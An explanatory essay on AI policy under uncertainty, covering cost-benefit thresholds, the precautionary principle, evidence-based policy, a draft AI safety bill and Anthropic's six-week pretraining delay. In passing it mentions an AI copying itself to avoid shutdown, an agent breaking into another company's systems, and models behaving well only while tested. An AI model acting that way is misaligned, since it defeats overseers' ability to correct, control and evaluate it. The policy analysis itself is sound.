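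Percentage points make Sam look more stubborn than he is, since he starts so low. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a logarithmic measure. If *p* is someone's risk now and *q* the risk after an answer, the information in that answer is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

The question's value is the average of *D* over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. Dividing that by the person's total uncertainty, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), gives the share of that uncertainty the question would be expected to remove. Learning whether the first event happens would be expected to remove about 4% of Ruth's uncertainty and 11% of Sam's. Real cruxes were about as weak in the adversarial collaboration, where the best question for the median participant removed about 5% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics.

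Ruth and Sam should also check whether the answer would bring them closer. They are 9 points apart now, and would be 10.5 points apart after a "yes" or 5.5 after a "no". Given how likely each thinks a "yes" is, Ruth expects a gap of 7.5 points and Sam expects a gap of 6, so both expect to disagree less by 2029.

Before a close vote, two officials who disagree about the threat to elections could skip most of this and agree on which researchers will measure the effect of fake content.

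Ruth and Sam should keep what they wrote. If an AI copies itself to avoid shutdown and Sam is still at 1%, Ruth can ask him what he had in mind when he wrote 5.5%. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2028 and Ruth is still at 10%, Sam can ask her the same about her 6%.

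## Deciding what to do while the doubt remains

Governments can't wait until 2029 to see whether Ruth or Sam was closer to the truth about losing control of AI, and often they don't need to. An official deciding whether to fund a safety measure has to ask how likely the danger must be for the measure to be worth its cost. The official should fund it if Ruth's 10% and Sam's 1% are both above that threshold, and turn it down if both are below. In either case, it doesn't matter whether one of them is irrational.

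### The threshold formula

Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a share *r* of a loss *L*. If the loss has probability *p*, the measure saves *p* × *L* × *r* on average, so it pays when

*p* > *C* / (*L* × *r*)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and makes a $10 trillion catastrophe a tenth less likely. A tenth of $10 trillion is $1 trillion, and $10 billion is 1% of that, so the measure is worth its cost if the catastrophe would otherwise have more than a 1% chance of happening. These numbers are invented, and changing any of them would change the 1% threshold.

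| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1% |
| **The measure costs $1 billion** | 0.1% |
| **The measure costs $100 billion** | 10% |
| **The catastrophe would cost $1 trillion** | 10% |
| **The catastrophe would cost $100 trillion** | 0.1% |
| **The measure prevents half of the loss** | 0.2% |
| **The measure prevents a hundredth of the loss** | 10% |
| **The measure also does $20 billion of harm** | 3% |

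The share of the risk that a measure would prevent matters as much as the probability of catastrophe and is often as uncertain, but people argue mostly about the probability.

Making a measure cheaper can get people to agree on it when debate has failed. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's final estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If those estimates applied to the catastrophe in this example, both groups should support the $1 billion measure, but only the worried group should support the $10 billion one.

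The harm a measure does may depend on whether the danger is real. Suppose slowing AI down would cost people $90 billion in lost benefits if AI is safe, but nothing extra if it isn't, because the catastrophe would have destroyed those benefits anyway. If *B* is the lost benefits, the threshold becomes (*C* + *B*) / (*L* × *r* + *B*), which is about 9% instead of 1%.

A measure can also create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. If a pause prevents 10% of the expected loss at home but adds 6% by moving the work to less careful countries, it prevents only 4% overall, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it rises to 2.5%. If the move adds 12%, the pause increases the expected loss, and no probability of catastrophe can justify it.

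For elections, it can be easier to start with the cost of a measure and use the formula to work out how much damage would justify it. Suppose a government plans to spend $20 million on a team that exposes fake content quickly, the chance that fakes would decide the election is 1%, and the team would prevent a quarter of such cases. The team is worth its cost if a wrongly decided election does at least $8 billion of damage. In a country of 80 million voters, that is $100 per voter, which most people could judge more easily than the damage to democracy as a whole.

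### Three objections to the calculation

Very large losses can overwhelm everything else in the formula, so anyone could justify almost any expense by describing a large enough disaster. If a government values each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion. The $10 billion measure would then be worth its cost at a probability of 1 in 800,000, and counting future generations would lower the threshold further.

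One reply is that blocking AI also carries a tiny chance of an enormous loss, because AI might help stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Officials can also avoid the problem when they choose between measures against the same danger. If one measure costs $10 billion and prevents 10% of the loss, and another costs $1 billion and prevents 5%, the second prevents five times as much per dollar, however large or likely the loss is. Officials can use this comparison to decide which measure to fund first, but not how much to spend in total.

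Delay also causes deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still wants AI companies to slow down. The formula has to count both the cures that caution would delay (*B*) and the lives it might save (*L*).

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the third objection, that low probabilities are guesses. But an official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the lowest and highest estimates that informed people defend are on the same side of it, a more exact number wouldn't change the decision. If the threshold falls between them, the official has a good reason to pay for more evidence or look for a cheaper measure.

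### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule of thumb for acting under this kind of doubt. Many governments agreed to one version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be used as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. France wrote the principle into its constitution in 2005.

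David Gee defends the precautionary principle in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the 2013 report that listed the 88 alleged false alarms. He argues that governments must act on weaker evidence than scientists need to establish a cause if they are to respond in time. Research and public debate about smoking and lung cancer lasted more than 40 years before governments applied what scientists knew. By contrast, regulators acted promptly on three hazardous chemicals after doctors or victims noticed four to seven cases of very rare cancers or reduced sperm counts. Gee thinks precaution matters most when much more is unknown than known, as with new technologies.

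His evidence shows that waiting can do great harm when the danger is real. It can't show how well precaution would work across all warnings, because most of the agency's case studies are of hazards that people now accept as real. Only five of the 34 describe precautionary action.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that its strong form forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. Longer drug trials protect patients from side effects, but some people die waiting for the drug. Closing nuclear plants prevents nuclear accidents, but it may lead people to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others, which tend to be the risks of keeping things as they are.

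For AI, the strong principle would forbid building systems that might escape control. It would also forbid stopping if that might leave authoritarian governments with the most powerful AI, a risk Amodei gives as one reason for opposing a pause. Because the principle rules out both options, it can't help anyone choose between them.

Gee and Sunstein agree more than this suggests. Gee criticises definitions that cover the pros and cons of acting and not acting too narrowly, and Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Both want officials to compare the dangers of acting with those of not acting. They differ mainly in which mistake they expect governments to make. Gee thinks companies that profit from a product will delay action against it, while Sunstein thinks a frightened public will demand too much action.

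### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill, partly because it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. Others called for "evidence-based" AI policy, and in 2025 researchers argued over what the phrase should mean.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They pointed out that people had used the same demand to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They wanted governments to begin by making it easier to find and study AI's risks, and proposed 15 goals for doing so.

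Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended the phrase in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). But they too wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test companies' models. The two groups therefore agree on much of what governments should do first, but still disagree about how much to do before the evidence arrives.

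The history of leaded petrol supports Casper and colleagues' argument. Gee reports that the industry kept a near monopoly on research into the health effects of its product from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators who waited for evidence depended on the industry to supply it. AI companies have a similar advantage because they decide who can examine their unreleased models. If a government acts only on proof of danger, a company has less reason to look for that proof.

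Tobacco, fossil fuels and leaded petrol were all real dangers. They show that calling for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is. People who demanded more evidence about irradiated bacon, for example, were right to do so.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk. The experts described two partial solutions that governments and companies were developing: deciding beforehand which new evidence will trigger which safety measures, and making developers show that a model is safe before they release it.

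### Five measures compared

A government that can't yet tell whether a fear is warranted has at least five kinds of measure to choose from.

| Measure | If the fear is baseless | If the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay for evidence** | Wastes research money and some of the companies' time | Saves nothing directly, but lets people act sooner and on the right problem |
| **Run small, reversible trials** | Delays the full benefits until the trial ends | Limits the first harm to a few people, if it can be contained |
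| **Build resilience** | Often pays anyway, by protecting against ordinary accidents and crimes | Reduces the damage, perhaps not enough against a very capable system |
| **Agree on triggers in advance** | Costs little, unless a faulty test sets one off | Saves the time people would spend arguing after a warning |
| **Slow down** | Postpones the benefits for everyone | Gives people more time to prepare, which helps only if they use it |

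**Paying for evidence** is worthwhile when the result could change a decision. Suppose slowing AI down would cost $100 billion and would save $1 trillion if it prevented a catastrophe, so it is worth doing only if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 10%. An official who puts that chance at 5% would not do it. Suppose also that a study has a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise the official's estimate to 21%, while any other result would lower it to 1%. After an alarming result, slowing down would save $210 billion on average for $100 billion, a gain of $110 billion. A 20% chance of that gain is worth $22 billion, so the study is worth buying at any lower price. If an alarming result would raise the estimate only to 8%, the official would still not slow AI down, and the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

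Governments have tended to spend little on studying the hazards of new technologies. According to Gee, over two decades only about 3% of the European Union's €28.5 billion budget for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying potential hazards. For AI, lack of access may limit this research more than lack of money. Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require AI companies to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

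**Small trials** suit harms that become visible when people use a technology. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, delaying adoption also delays the learning. That generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an AI tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A trial in one hospital, with doctors still making their own diagnoses, could have exposed the fault with little risk to patients.

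Gans's argument also applies to elections. A country could try a new rule for labelling AI-made advertisements in a few local contests and drop it if it confused voters. The argument fails for a system that might copy itself to other computers, because nobody could be sure of being able to end the trial.

**Resilience** is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor want it to be the main defence against catastrophic risks from AI. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Repairing software flaws is one way to build resilience, and it protects a hospital from human criminals and from a rogue AI. If a $10 billion repair programme would prevent $8 billion of ordinary crime, concern about AI has to justify only the remaining $2 billion,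 and the threshold in the first example falls from 1% to 0.2%.

Resilience takes time to build, so people who favour it may also have a reason to slow AI development. After an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

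**Triggers agreed in advance** already exist in stock markets. After a sudden crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers. These halt trading when prices move too far too fast, so nobody has to argue for a halt during a crash. For AI, a government could decide that if evaluators find a model can copy itself and evade shutdown, its developer must stop using it until a corrected version passes the same test.

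This would help slow institutions keep up and make it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

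Triggers are only as reliable as the tests that set them off, and a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check such a limit without judging whether a model is safe, but it would also slow harmless research.

**Slowing down** gives up the most of the five options if the fear is baseless, and it is the hardest to do alone. Each AI company might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the others. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could prove they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

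People who disagree about the danger can often support the first four measures, because those measures have low thresholds. They argue most fiercely over slowing down, where the threshold is more likely to fall between the two sides' estimates of the danger.

### Who has to prove the danger

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make that case to a federal court, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

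Under these rules the government has the burden of proof, so a model stays in use while its danger is in doubt. Hashim reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would hear about that harm when deciding whether the danger was imminent, but wouldn't be told to weigh it against the harm of blocking the model.

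The threshold formula shows why that omission matters. Suppose blocking a model for three months would cost $5 billion and completely prevent the harm. If the model threatens a loss of $1 trillion, blocking it is worth the cost at any probability above 0.5%. If it threatens only $1 billion, the smallest loss the draft covers, blocking it costs more than the damage, even if the damage is certain. A judge who required the same degree of proof in both cases would get at least one wrong, so the standard should fall as the possible loss rises.

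Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when needed. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with AI can't be undone.

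Both concerns are reasonable, and a time limit could address much of each. Cimino compared the draft to emergency powers over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz notes that under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is told. An AI law could let the government block a model for two weeks on modest evidence and require stronger evidence for each extension. The government would then have time to examine a dangerous model before it spread, and a mistaken block would keep a safe model out of use for only two weeks.

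Two rival bills would put more of the burden on companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would set standards for the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

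Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests shaped its draft. People can judge the clauses without knowing whether he is right, just as they can judge Clark's evidence without knowing his motives. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to use a well-defined administrative process to block a model that presents an "unacceptable risk", including one that a company uses only internally. That wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent.

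### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

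The AI Futures Project estimated that delaying the training run would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so each day of delay to the training run postpones them by little more than an hour.

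Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor but barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives estimates for both waiting periods, assuming that companies keep to them while AI does more and more of AI research.

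| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60- to 90-day wait** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research would slow only slightly, because companies could keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures all come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

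If the fear is baseless, Anthropic loses some revenue from the six-week delay, and its customers wait a few weeks longer for a better product. If the danger is real, the two or three days are probably worth less than the work Anthropic does in the meantime. A thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards, so better security reduces the danger even if it doesn't postpone it. The estimates in days don't include that benefit.

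Suppose the delay would cost Anthropic $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion (both figures are invented). For the world, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. If Anthropic would bear only a hundredth of the loss, the delay is worthwhile for the company only if it lowers the probability by more than 2 percentage points. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore slow down much less than the public would want, even if it judges the danger correctly.

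Some critics think measures of this size are not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait he changed that to 85. He wants the driver to stop. Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

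Whether Häggström's driver should stop depends on how close the edge is and what harm stopping would do. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital might reasonably keep going slowly if the edge was probably far away. But slowing only from 90 to 85 would not prevent a fall or give the driver much more time to see the edge.
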